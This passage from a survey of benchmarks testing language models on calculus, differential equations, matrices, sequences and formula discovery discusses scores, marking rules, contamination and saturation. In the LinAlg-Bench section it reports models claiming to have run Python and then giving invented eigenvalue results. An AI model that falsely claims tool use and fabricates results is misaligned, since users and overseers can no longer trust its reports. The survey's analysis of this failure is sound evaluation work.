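| GPT-4.1 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 52.5% | 64.8% | 35.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 72.6% | 44.3% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 60.1% | 77.8% | 45.0% | 71.4% |

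The last three models, which reason at length before they answer, did far better than the first three. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored low partly because the students kept problems that it failed.

The marking rule can also reject good answers. In the example above, replacing (1 − x)/ε with (1 − x²)/(2ε) gives an equally good approximation for small ε, but the two formulas differ at the values the program tries. The students therefore had to word each problem so that only one formula could be right, which is harder for approximations than for exact solutions. When a language model marked the full solutions and gave partial credit, DeepSeek V3 scored 57.6% on boundary layers instead of 22.5%.

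The students also found reliable ways to make a problem harder for a model:

- **Disguise a familiar equation.** One well-known equation describes a population that grows as it spreads. Adding a steady drift only makes the whole pattern move, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed the speed of the wave arbitrarily and got the wrong solution.
- **Add a term that equals zero.** The students inserted a complicated expression that vanishes at the solution, so the old answer still works. Models that could often solve the original equation then guessed functions of a different form.
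- **Ask for particular constants.** For x⁴y‴ = y with given starting values at x = 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right general form near zero but left two constants undetermined.

Roggeveen and colleagues did not report how often each trick worked, so these examples don't show how common the weaknesses are. The first two examples are failures of robustness.

A later benchmark, *CAM-Bench* (2026), covers computational and applied mathematics more broadly and asks for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Several leading models got between 70.0% and 83.8% of the problems right in ordinary mathematical writing. When they could not correct their proofs in response to errors, none proved more than 19.67% of the problems in Lean, even with 32 attempts. GPT-5.4 reached 44.00% with such corrections. Much of the gap comes from Lean's syntax and conventions, so it does not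 mean that the informal arguments were wrong.

### From a description to an equation

In practice, people often have to derive the equation from a description in words. Samanjata, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Solve Ordinary Differential Equations?*, gave five models ten problems of this kind, on cooling, circuits, population growth and other topics. Each model had to write the first-order equation and then a Python program to compute the answer.

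The models scored between 96% and 98% for the equations but between 40% and 70% for the final answers. Samanjata and colleagues see this as a gap between understanding a problem and solving it. The evidence for this is limited. All five models solved the same four problems and failed the same three, so the ranking, with Llama 3.3 70B first and the newer GPT-5.2 last, depends only on the other three problems.

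The problems that every model failed are also surprisingly easy. One is to find the initial temperature of a body that, in a room at 30°F, is at 0°F after 10 minutes and 15°F after 20. The gap between the body and the room halves from 30 to 15 degrees in those ten minutes, so it was 60 degrees at the start, and the answer is −30°F. Another is to find how long 60 bacteria that double every 20 minutes take to reach 20,000, which is about 168 minutes.

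The instructions may explain these failures. The models had to use one of two numerical solvers, which start from a known value and step forward in time. All three failed problems ask for an unknown starting value or an unknown time, so a program needs extra steps beyond running the solver. The high scores for the equations also need some caution, because when a final answer was wrong, two language models rated how similar the equation was to the reference. The 96% is therefore partly an average of similarity ratings.

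### Choosing a numerical method

A numerical solver has to suit the equation. For example, the solution of y′ = −1000y decays toward zero almost at once. An explicit method computes the next value from the current one. With a time step of 0.01, the next value is y + 0.01·(−1000y) = −9y, so the computed solution grows ninefold in magnitude at each step. An implicit method evaluates the right-hand side at the unknown next value, which gives y/11, so the computed solution shrinks as it should. Equations that force explicit methods to take tiny steps are called stiff. Implicit methods suit them better but take more computation per step.

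Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SciML Agents*, wrote equations that look stiff but are not. An equation in this style is

y′ = −1000·(sin(t + π/2) − cos(t))·y − y

The bracket is always zero, so the equation is y′ = −y and an explicit method is the right choice. Their three sets hide the simplification behind trigonometric identities, algebra or inverse functions. One prompt asked only for a choice of method, while a guided prompt told the model to simplify the coefficients first and gave rules of thumb for stiffness.

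| Model | Trigonometric, plain | Trigonometric, guided | Algebraic, plain | Algebraic, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.4% | 56.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 100% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 54.4% | 89.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One instruction raised GPT-4.1's score on the trigonometric equations from 21.7% to 100%, so its performance under the plain prompt clearly understated its competence at simplifying them.

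A perfect score is harder to interpret because the right answer is "explicit" for every problem, so a model that always chose explicit methods would also score 100%. A fair test would need to include stiff equations. Gaonkar and colleagues also give three example identities, two of which are wrong as written. For instance, they give sin(t + π/2) + cos(t) as zero, when it equals 2cos(t). If the problems contain the same errors, some of the equations may be stiff after all.

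Gaonkar and colleagues' second benchmark, ODE-1000, tests the whole task. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 descriptions of real-world situations, each with a known exact solution, and a model has to turn each description into a program whose result is within 1% of that solution. The researchers trained small models on 900 of the descriptions and tested them on the other 100. Before training, 21% of Llama 2 7B's programs ran without crashing and 47.62% of those were accurate, so it solved about 10% of the problems. After training, every program ran and 87% were accurate. Qwen3 8B came close to 100% with only a careful prompt and an example.

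These descriptions lead to simple equations, and the model only has to call an existing solver. *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery* (2026) instead requires an AI agent to write the solver itself in basic Python. It uses 111 families of often stiff equations from biology, the largest with 77 changing quantities. A solution has to match reference values to within an error of 10⁻⁴.

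Solving partial differential equations, such as those for heat or flowing water, involves further choices because a program has to divide up space as well as time. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write such programs with several software libraries. In *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows*, Wan, Zhang and Sun (2026) review the use of language models to formulate these equations, set up solvers and turn simulations into design decisions. One unsolved problem they list is reasoning suited to particular kinds of equation.

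## Matrices, number sequences and formulas from data

Calculus problems start from a formula and usually end in one, but researchers have also tested transformers on problems that start from numbers. In linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, both the question and the answer are grids of numbers. In number sequences and symbolic regression (finding a formula that fits a table of data), the model is given only numbers and has to find the rule behind them.

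### Matrices and approximate answers

Each entry in the product of two matrices is found by multiplying a row of the first by a column of the second, pair by pair, and adding the results. Multiplying a matrix by its inverse gives the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors, and they determine whether a differential system is stable. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1.

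Charton (2021), in *Linear algebra with transformers*, trained small transformers on nine tasks of this kind, using random matrices and answers computed by a standard numerical program. Charton rounded every number to three significant digits, so that 3.14 became 314 × 10⁻², and compared four ways of writing the numbers as tokens.

| How the network reads 3.14 | Tokens per number | Size of vocabulary |
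|---|---|---|
| +, 3, 1, 4, E-2 | 5 | 210 |
| +, 314, E-2 | 3 | 1,100 |
| 314, E-2 | 2 | 2,000 |
| a single token for the whole number | 1 | 30,000 |

A 20 × 20 matrix takes about 2,000 tokens in the first code and 400 in the last, one-token code. But the one-token code doesn't show that 3.14 and 3.15 are close, so the network has to learn that from examples. Multiplication worked well only with the two longer codes. For inversion, the best network used the one-token code for input and the three-token code for output.

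An answer counted as correct if its error was within a tolerance. Suppose the correct eigenvalues are 10, 4 and −6, and the network gives 10.2, 4.1 and −5.9. The errors add up to 0.4, which is 2% of 20, the sum of the correct eigenvalues' absolute values. The answer passes at a tolerance of 5% and fails at 1%. For an inverse, Charton multiplied the network's answer by the original matrix and measured how far the result was from the identity matrix. The scores below are for 5 × 5 matrices, from the best network for each task.

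| Task | Within 5% | Within 1% | Within 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Eigenvalues of symmetric matrices | 100% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Eigenvalues with their directions | 93.5% | 67.5% | 11.8% |
| Inversion | 90.0% | 60.0% | 24.7% |

Accepting answers within a tolerance changes what a test measures. One missed carry makes a long sum wrong, so exact marking tests whether a network follows every step of a procedure. Approximate marking can give credit for a good estimate, however the network reached it. Charton found an example with the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices. Squaring the errors before adding them gives most of the weight to the largest eigenvalues, and by that measure a network scored close to 100% from the start of training. By the ordinary measure, a network of this size never got beyond 25%. The first score was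 easy to reach because the largest eigenvalues of random matrices are fairly predictable from the spread of their entries.

Inversion has the reverse problem, because a tiny error can ruin the answer. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has an inverse with rows (101, −100) and (−100, 100). If a network writes 102 instead of 101, its answer is within 0.3% of the true inverse. But multiplying that answer by the original matrix gives (2, 1) as the first row instead of (1, 0). In Charton's test, 98.2% of the answers were within 5% of the true inverse, but only 89.6% passed the multiplication check. Almost all the failures were on matrices like this one, which are close to having no inverse. Any method that works to three digits would struggle with these matrices, so the failures are weak evidence about whether the network had learned to invert.

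### Larger and different matrices

The networks didn't extrapolate to new matrix sizes. One trained on 5 × 5 matrices could not handle any other size, although it learned sizes 6 and 7 from about 25 million further examples, fewer than the 40 million it had needed for size 5. Training on a mixture of sizes from 5 to 20 brought eigenvalue accuracy to 100% at 5% tolerance, but this result also covers only sizes within the training range.

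The networks' accuracy on other kinds of matrices depended on the distribution of the numbers in their training data. Charton trained a network on symmetric matrices with entries drawn evenly from −10 to 10. With a tolerance of 2%, it scored 100% on new matrices of that kind, 7% when the spread of the entries was 20% wider, and 0% on matrices whose eigenvalues were all positive. Another network was trained on matrices whose eigenvalues followed a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve. It scored between 94% and 100% on every kind of matrix in the test.

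Charton took this as evidence against memorisation, since almost no matrix in the Laplace set has only positive eigenvalues. But if the five eigenvalues are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, about one matrix in 32 has only positive ones, which would be more than a million in a training run of 40 million. The result shows that a network trained on a well-chosen set of matrices can handle a much wider range of matrices than one trained on an obvious set. It is weaker evidence that the network went beyond its training set.

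*LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq, 2026) tested ten general language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 660 problems that required exact answers by written calculation, without tools. One task was to compute the determinant, a number that is zero exactly when a matrix has no inverse. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on 3 × 3 determinants, but on 5 × 5 determinants the best four scored at least 74% and the weakest four scored between 0% and 12%.

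Every model scored at or near zero on finding the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Many responses set up the right equation, claimed to run a program such as Python, and then gave invented results. Some of these results were plausible. In 45% of a sample of 20, the eigenvalues added up to the correct total, which is easy to find by adding the diagonal entries. Charton's network did this task almost perfectly, but it needed only approximate answers, its matrices were symmetric, and it was trained on nothing else.

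### The rule behind a sequence

In a matrix problem, the question names the operation. A sequence such as 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 comes with no instructions. The differences between its terms are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which suggests the rule

uₙ = uₙ₋₁ + n, with u₀ = 1

and a next term of 16 + 6 = 22. A rule like this, which computes each term from earlier ones, is a recurrence. No finite list of terms settles the rule. After 1, 2, 4, the next term could be 7, or it could be 8 if the terms double.

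d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, compared two transformers of the same design. One wrote the recurrence, and a program then computed further terms from it. The other predicted the further terms directly. Their training sequences came from random recurrences with up to ten operations, and the first terms lay between −10 and 10. An answer was correct if every predicted term matched almost exactly, so a rule in an unusual but equivalent form still counted.

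They also showed the networks the first 15 terms of each of 10,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

| Test | Writes the rule | Predicts the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Generated whole-number sequences, next ten terms | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Generated decimal sequences, next ten terms | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Encyclopedia, next term | 33.4% | 53.1% |
| Encyclopedia, next ten terms | 19.2% | 27.4% |

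On the generated sequences, writing the rule worked better than predicting terms directly, and its advantage grew with the number of terms requested. A correct rule gives the hundredth term as reliably as the next one, while direct predictions become less accurate further along the sequence. For decimal sequences, the accuracy of rule writing barely fell as the number of requested terms increased.

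The order was reversed on the encyclopedia's sequences. d'Ascoli and colleagues attribute this to sequences, such as the prime numbers, that cannot be written as a recurrence in the network's vocabulary. The rule-writer still found some neat answers. For the last two digits of the powers of 2 (…, 32, 64, 28, 56, 12), it wrote "double the previous term and keep the remainder after dividing by 100". It also beat two Mathematica commands made for such problems, the better of which got the next ten terms right for 14.8% of the sequences. With 25 terms to work from, its lead narrowed, and it scored 21.3% against 19.5%.

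A correct next term is weak evidence that a rule is right. The rule-writer's rules gave the right next term for 33.4% of the encyclopedia's sequences but the right next ten terms for only 19.2%. So more than two-fifths of the rules that got the next term right were wrong.

It was also less robust than the direct predictor to larger starting terms. When the first terms of decimal sequences ranged from −100 to 100 instead of −10 to 10, its accuracy at a looser tolerance fell from 60.7% to 27.9%, while the direct predictor stayed at about 60%. The recurrences were of the same kind as before, so it failed to extrapolate to larger numbers.

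Sometimes the network found a formula that closely fitted a sequence but was not the rule that generated it. For the sequence 0.33n, it could not write 0.33 directly, because its vocabulary of constants was mostly small whole numbers. It answered −cos(3)·n/3, which fits closely because −cos(3)/3 is about 0.329997.

### Laws from data

Symbolic regression has the same difficulty, and a language model may also have memorized the equations. The usual test set consists of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. A model that sees the variable names and a description of the problem may recognize the equation and write it down without using the data. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B. Its error on Feynman's equations dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would normally improve step by step.

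Their benchmark has two parts. The first, LSR-Transform, rearranges known laws. Feynman's equation for the energy of an oscillator is

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

and the benchmark asks for the mass instead:

m = 4E / ((ω² + ω₀²)x²)

Swapping variables in this way gave 471 candidates. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those that SymPy could not solve and those much longer than the originals, which left 111.

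The second part, LSR-Synth, contains 128 invented laws in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. Each combines familiar terms with a new one. For example, a reaction rate might combine the standard term −kA², where A is the concentration, with an invented one, kA²/(1 + βA⁴). GPT-4o generated the terms and evaluated their novelty, and two experts checked that the resulting laws were plausible.

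The main score, symbolic accuracy, is the share of problems where the answer has the same form as the true law, whatever its constants. GPT-4o marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 94.6% of a sample of 130. The best system in 2025 scored 31.5% on the rearranged laws. The best scores on the invented laws ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. GPT-4o-mini got 7.2% of the rearranged laws right without seeing any data, so rearranging didn't fully prevent recall. Two later studies, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) and *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026), used only the invented laws for this reason.

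### Fitting the data and finding the law

Scores on LLM-SRBench have since risen sharply for numerical accuracy but hardly at all for symbolic accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, solved 79.1% of the problems with invented laws, counting a problem as solved if the formula came within 1% of the correct value at every test point. The best system in *Learning to Design SR Solvers* reached a symbolic accuracy of 10.3% to 12.7%, depending on the language model it used.

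The two measures can differ because different formulas can give nearly the same values over a limited range. Between 0 and 0.5, x − x³/6 stays within 0.1% of sin(x). At x = 3, it gives −1.5, while sin(x) is about 0.14.

High numerical scores also need not come from the language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a small model 33 numerical tools, which GPT-5.5 had helped to develop by studying failures on LLM-SRBench. The model scored 0% without the tools, while a program that ran each tool in a fixed order and picked the best formula scored 77.5% without the model. On 240 versions of Feynman problems not used to develop the tools, the full system solved 63.8%, the tools alone 62.1%, and the best earlier method 44.6%.

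Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth*. Their program built formulas from a fixed list of powers, exponentials, logarithms, sines and products, adding up to five terms one at a time. It solved 77.7% of the invented laws to within 1%, ignoring up to 5% of the test points, but found the right form for only 19.8%. Adding a language model's suggestions to the list made almost no difference. When the list was cut down to polynomials, the suggestions raised the numerical score from 27.5% to 58.1%. The invented laws are new, but their parts are mostly familiar, so an ordinary search can find a close fit without scientific knowledge.

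Symbolic accuracy can be unreliable because it depends on a judge. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges often altered the constants in the true law. Setting a constant to zero deletes a term, which can make a wrong formula look right. Scores were in single digits when GPT-5 was the judge and was warned against this mistake. Yao and colleagues accepted a formula only if their judge approved it in all ten trials. Because judging methods differ, scores from different studies are hard to compare.

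Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested more recent models on problems closer to research, collecting 118 from published papers. To measure recall, they gave fourteen models only the names of the inputs and outputs and asked for the best published formula. All fourteen reproduced it for 11 problems, and none did for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1% of them.

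They then altered a published formula for each problem, for instance by adding a term, and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered formula. A model that gave the published formula instead got half marks. GPT-6 averaged 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 58.7%, while ten of the other models averaged between 42% and 53%, roughly what they would get by submitting the published formula every time.

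In a separate test on real data, Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem. The formula that fitted the data better also did better on a checklist of scientific requirements only 53.6% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. One formula for a nuclear physics problem fitted best because it included a peak that does not exist.

### How these domains differ from calculus

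| Domain | Is the rule given? | How can a marker check the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | Yes, and it dictates each step | Repeat the calculation |
| Integration | Yes, but the solver must choose a method | Differentiate the answer |
| Matrices | Yes, as a fixed procedure | Repeat the calculation, or multiply back for an inverse |
| Number sequences | No | Compare further terms, if they are known |
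| Formulas from data | No | Test the fit on new data, or compare with the law if the tester chose it |

A formula for a sequence or a set of measurements can pass every available check and still be wrong about the next case, whereas an integral that passes its check is correct wherever it is defined. These tests therefore reward good guesses about which rule is most likely. A tester can grade the rule itself only by inventing the law in advance, and the results on LLM-SRBench show that even then a model may fit the data well without finding the law.

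## Fixed sets of calculus problems for general language models

Lample and Charton generated all of their network's training examples, so they knew what the training data contained. A general language model is trained on a huge collection of text that includes textbooks, lecture notes and worked solutions, and its developer rarely publishes the contents. When such a model solves an integral, a researcher usually can't tell whether it worked out the answer or reproduced a solution from its training text.

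Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial language model knows what range of problems it was trained on, so nobody else can tell whether a test problem requires extrapolation. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, is also hard to rule out. Piotrowski and colleagues could search Lample and Charton's training set for near-duplicates, but they could not do the same for a commercial model. However, the scores describe models that people actually use, and the test can include any problem a person can write in words or notation.

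Writing new problems is one way to limit contamination. *LiveBench* (2024) generates its integration questions as Lample and Charton's backward generator does, by drawing a random function and differentiating it. One question is the integral of 5sec²(5x + 1) − 8sin(7 − 8x). Most people would answer tan(5x + 1) − cos(7 − 8x), but the reference answer expands the cosine into two products, so the marking program has to test whether the two forms are equal. Generated questions also reflect the generator's bias towards certain shapes of problem. Most other sets take their problems from competitions, textbooks and exams.

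### MATH and saturation

*MATH*, published in 2021, consists of high-school competition problems, and developers have commonly reported a score on it when releasing a model. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, tested 60 model versions on 500 of the problems before it stopped adding new models. In the final table of its *MATH 500* (2026), dated 9 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 96.4%, followed by Grok 4 with 96.2% and GPT-5 with 96.0%.

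Each of the 500 problems is worth 0.2 points, so those three models were only two problems apart. Fourteen models were within twelve problems of the top. By chance alone, the score of a model with a true success rate of 96% would typically vary by about 0.9 points from one sample of 500 problems to another. The benchmark had reached saturation, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to separate them. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* dates the saturation of Saxton's school questions to 2023, when GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored above 90%.

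Vals AI also raised the possibility of contamination, since the problems have been public for years. Memorised answers would make a high score less impressive, but the table can't show how much they contributed to the scores.

The remaining mistakes can be basic. Vals AI shows one problem in which the model had to find 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrote this as 3 + cot²20° + cot²40° + cot²80°. It then claimed that the three squares add up to 8, although in its numerical check it gave them as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031, which add up to about 9. It answered 11 instead of 12.

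Models with similar scores on single problems can also differ greatly in reliability. When Li and colleagues gave models 500 *MATH* problems one at a time, Qwen3 4B Thinking got 97.6% right and R1 Qwen 7B got 93.0%. With six problems in each prompt, Qwen3 4B Thinking still got 96.4%, but R1 Qwen 7B fell to 69.8%.

### A university calculus course

*Benchmarking AI Mathematical Capabilities* (2025) evaluated seven chatbots between September and December 2024 on three tests and a final exam from a second-semester calculus course. A correct first answer earned ten points, and a correct answer after a hint earned five. The chatbots averaged 83.3%, and the best, Gemini Advanced with 1.5 Pro, scored 91.7%. They averaged 95.2% on the first test, which covered basic integration, but 79.5% on the second, which added applications.

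The answer key makes these scores less reliable. One question in the final exam asks for

∫ (1 + 1/x³)⁴ · (1/x⁴) dx, from x = −1 to x = 1

The answer key gives −32/15 for an integral that diverges. The function is never negative, so its integral can't be negative, and it grows so fast near x = 0 that the area under it is infinite. The key's answer comes from applying a substitution across x = 0, where the function is undefined. Two chatbots gave −32/15 right away, and three more gave it after the researchers told them to use substitution. A chatbot that correctly said the integral diverges would have lost points. The key to another question has the wrong sign on its last term.

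Most of the failures on the final exam's volume-of-revolution problem, which involved a solid formed by spinning a region around a line, were mistakes in polynomial algebra. Five chatbots first got the volume wrong. The researchers' notes show that four of them made a mistake in expanding (−x² + 3x + 4)², and they record a wrong set-up for only one. The researchers, however, concluded that the chatbots lacked spatial reasoning, based on the fact that more than 70% of them failed on volumes of revolution.

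### Definite integrals with two answers

A definite integral is the area under a curve between two limits. Its value is a number, so a marker can check an answer both as a formula and as a decimal. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 317 definite integrals for *INTEGRALBENCH* from a graduate-level handbook and three series of integration competitions. They wanted harder problems than existing sets offered, since *MATH* has few challenging integrals and broader sets usually stop at undergraduate calculus.

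One of the problems, which they rated 4 out of 5 for difficulty, is

∫ arcsin(x/2) / (x·√(1 − x²)·√(1 − x²/4)) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1

The answer is (π/4)·ln 3, or about 0.862848. Tang and colleagues replaced the free parameters in some of the original problems with specific numbers so that every answer would have a decimal value. People checked the results by hand and rated the problems' difficulty. The set cost about $485 to build, and more than half of that went to the difficulty ratings.

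Nine models from 2025 or earlier each attempted every problem three times. They had to give a formula and a decimal to ten places, and the decimal counted as correct if it was within one millionth of the true value.

| Model | Decimal right at least once | Decimal right all three times | Formula right at least once | Formula right all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 50% | 29% | 56% | 38% |
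| DeepSeek-R1 | 45% | 30% | 54% | 38% |
| Doubao 1.5 thinking pro | 45% | 31% | 52% | 40% |
| QwQ 32B | 44% | 30% | 49% | 37% |
| o3-mini | 36% | 26% | 43% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27% | 18% | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 19% | 47% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 | 25% | 15% | 30% | 17% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 22% | 14% | 29% | 17% |

The difficulty ratings predicted the results well. Models solved almost every problem at levels 1 and 2, but their accuracy at levels 4 and 5 was often close to zero. The models were also inconsistent. Qwen3 235B found the right decimal in at least one of three attempts on 159 problems, but in all three on only 91.

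Every model scored higher on formulas than on decimals, GPT-4.1 by 20 points. Tang and colleagues concluded that the models were good at symbolic work but poor at evaluating their own formulas. This is plausible, since calculating (π/4)·ln 3 to six places without a calculator takes long multiplication. But the marking rule makes the conclusion uncertain. As they describe it, another language model wrote a program to evaluate the formula, and the formula passed if the result matched the decimal the tested model gave. A wrong formula with a matching wrong decimal would then pass, and a correct formula with a miscalculated decimal would fail. The conclusion holds only if the program's result was actually compared with the true value.

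Tang and colleagues describe a mismatch between formula and decimal as the most common failure, and they list four others without saying how often each occurred:

- The model wrote so much that it hit its length limit. In their example, it had already set up the right method and was calculating the decimal.
- It got stuck in a loop. One model copied out 2^((k+1)/2 + k/2 + 1) again and again instead of simplifying it. Tang and colleagues give the simplified form as 2^(k+2), but it is 2^(k+3/2).
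- It put the answer in the wrong format, so the marking program could not read it.
- It declined to give a formula. One model claimed that there was "no simple closed-form solution" and gave the decimal 1.7724538509, which is the square root of π.

The format errors are not evidence of weak calculus, and in the last example the model had the value but did not identify it. A low score on this benchmark therefore reflects other problems as well as weak mathematics.

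### The MIT Integration Bee

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology holds an integration contest each January, and students qualify through a written test. The integrals are hard for people, mainly because they have to spot a trick quickly. They are easy for software. Mathematica solved 99.38% of a collection of integrals from the contest in Abbasi's *Computer algebra independent integration tests* (2023).

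Integration bee problems were much harder for language models at first. *Could an LLM Qualify for the MIT Integration Bee* (Gregg, 2025) tested eleven versions of ChatGPT and Claude on 300 questions from the qualifying tests of 2010 to 2024. The best version got 53% right. The prompt asked for the solution only, which probably lowered the scores, because these models do better when they can write out their steps. A Claude model did the final marking by comparing answers with the official ones, so some marks may be wrong.

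*LADDER* (2025) reports that models that reason at length before answering did better on the 2025 qualifying test. OpenAI's o1 scored 80% and GPT-4o scored 42%. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50% to 73% after training on variants of integration problems. Most human entrants score between 15% and 30%, and the qualifying mark is 14 out of 20. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the gap between 53% and 80% is only a rough measure of progress.

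In 2025, Piotrowski and Yang turned the contest into a benchmark, *AntiderivBench*, with separate sets of problems from the qualifying tests and the competition itself. They tested commercial and open models and made harder versions by rewriting the original problems symbolically.

Later researchers have used it to measure the effect of training. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained two copies of Qwen3 4B against each other. One, the setter, writes a function together with its integral, and the other, the solver, tries to integrate the function. SymPy first checks the setter's pair by differentiating the integral. The setter's reward is then

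1 − (the share of attempts that the solver gets right)

if the pair is valid, and zero if it is not. Without the check, the setter could earn a high reward by writing impossible problems.

From the simple function −1/x, for example, the trained setter produced

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx

The answer is −sin(ln|x|)/x + C, so the setter multiplied the original function by sin(ln|x|) and differentiated the product. The table compares the solver after three rounds with the untrained model and with R-Zero, an earlier method that treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

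| Solver | Qualifier, one attempt | Qualifier, best of eight | Competition, one attempt | Competition, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5% | 80.0% | 28.8% | 57.0% |
| R-Zero | 62.0% | 80.7% | 30.5% | 55.5% |
| Setter, solver and SymPy | 74.6% | 84.4% | 51.0% | 71.4% |

On the qualifier problems, the training raised the one-attempt score by 22 points but the best-of-eight score by only 4. The untrained model could already solve most of these problems some of the time, and training mainly made it more consistent. On the competition problems, the best-of-eight score rose too, by 14 points, which suggests that the model learned to solve some problems it couldn't solve before. These results are for a small model and don't show what the strongest models can do.

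### The frontier at the end of 2026

One of the hardest benchmarks is now saturated, as *MATH* was before it. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its top tier opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

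AI systems have also solved famous open problems. The Decoder reported that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks.

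The strongest systems therefore clearly have the knowledge and reasoning ability a calculus course requires. If one of them gets an ordinary integral wrong, it probably knew the method and made a slip.

These achievements don't show how often such slips happen. A proof search needs only one success, because the checker rejects every failed attempt, but someone who asks a chatbot for an integral usually gets one answer and no checker. The number of attempts can matter a lot. Christian Stump and colleagues tested leading models on a set of advanced problems, and 41 remained unsolved after the first round (Ruhr University Bochum, 2026). When they put the same questions to the three best models 20 more times, only 16 remained unsolved, and two slower models with longer reasoning then solved 14 of those. The answers to the same question varied considerably from round to round.

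A fixed set is also too small to measure rare errors. A model that gets all 20 questions of a qualifying test right could still have an error rate of up to 14% on questions of that kind, at 95% confidence. For a perfect score on 500 questions, the limit is about 0.6%, or six wrong answers in every thousand.

Even that calculation is valid only if new problems resemble the old ones. A fixed set usually contains each problem in one form, so it can't show whether a model that integrates 30cos(39x) will also integrate 17cos(83x). The Ramanujan Machine research group built *ASyMOB* and found that leading models scored substantially lower on altered versions of its problems than on the originals.

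## Many versions of one problem

Researchers can test whether a model solves close variants of a problem by generating the variants themselves. They start from a seed problem and make perturbations, which are controlled changes that keep the solution method the same. If a model solves the seed but fails a perturbed version, they know exactly what changed.

### Perturbed derivations

Meadows, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *A Symbolic Framework for Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning and Generalisation with Transformers*, applied this idea to calculus. In one task, a model received two expressions and a variable, such as log(x), 1/x and x, and had to determine whether the second was the derivative of the first. A parallel task used integrals. Half of the pairs were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

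They trained five kinds of small network on these tasks and gave GPT-4 a prompt with four examples. They then changed the test problems in three ways. The scores below are averages over derivatives and integrals.

| Test problems | Small trained networks | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| New problems like those in training | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| Variables renamed with Greek letters | 68.1% | 64.0% |
| Expressions written as equations, e.g. Q(x) = log(x) | 65.6% | 66.5% |
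| Simpler problems with only one variable | 59.0% | 63.0% |

The small networks did worst on the simplest problems. They were trained only on problems with at least two variables, such as cos(ax) − z, and failed on cos(x), which would have been easier for a network that applied the rules of calculus. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, but it was close to guessing throughout and so could not fall much.

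GPT-4 did better on another task, judging whether the last equation of a derivation followed from the operation named beside it. It scored 77.8%, and 78.0% after the researchers replaced the variables with Greek letters. But when they changed the named operation so that the correct answer flipped, its score fell to 52.2%.

In a follow-up, *Generating Mathematical Derivations with Large Language Models*, Meadows, Valentino and Freitas (2023) asked models to write the derivations. Renaming the symbols lowered the score of one small trained network from 87.3 to 24.4 out of 100, while GPT-4's score fell from 82.8 to 81.6. These scores measure how much the text overlaps with a reference derivation, and the researchers found that such measures miss fine-grained errors in reasoning. The scores are therefore better evidence of sensitivity to notation than of correctness.

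### One limit, 299 problems

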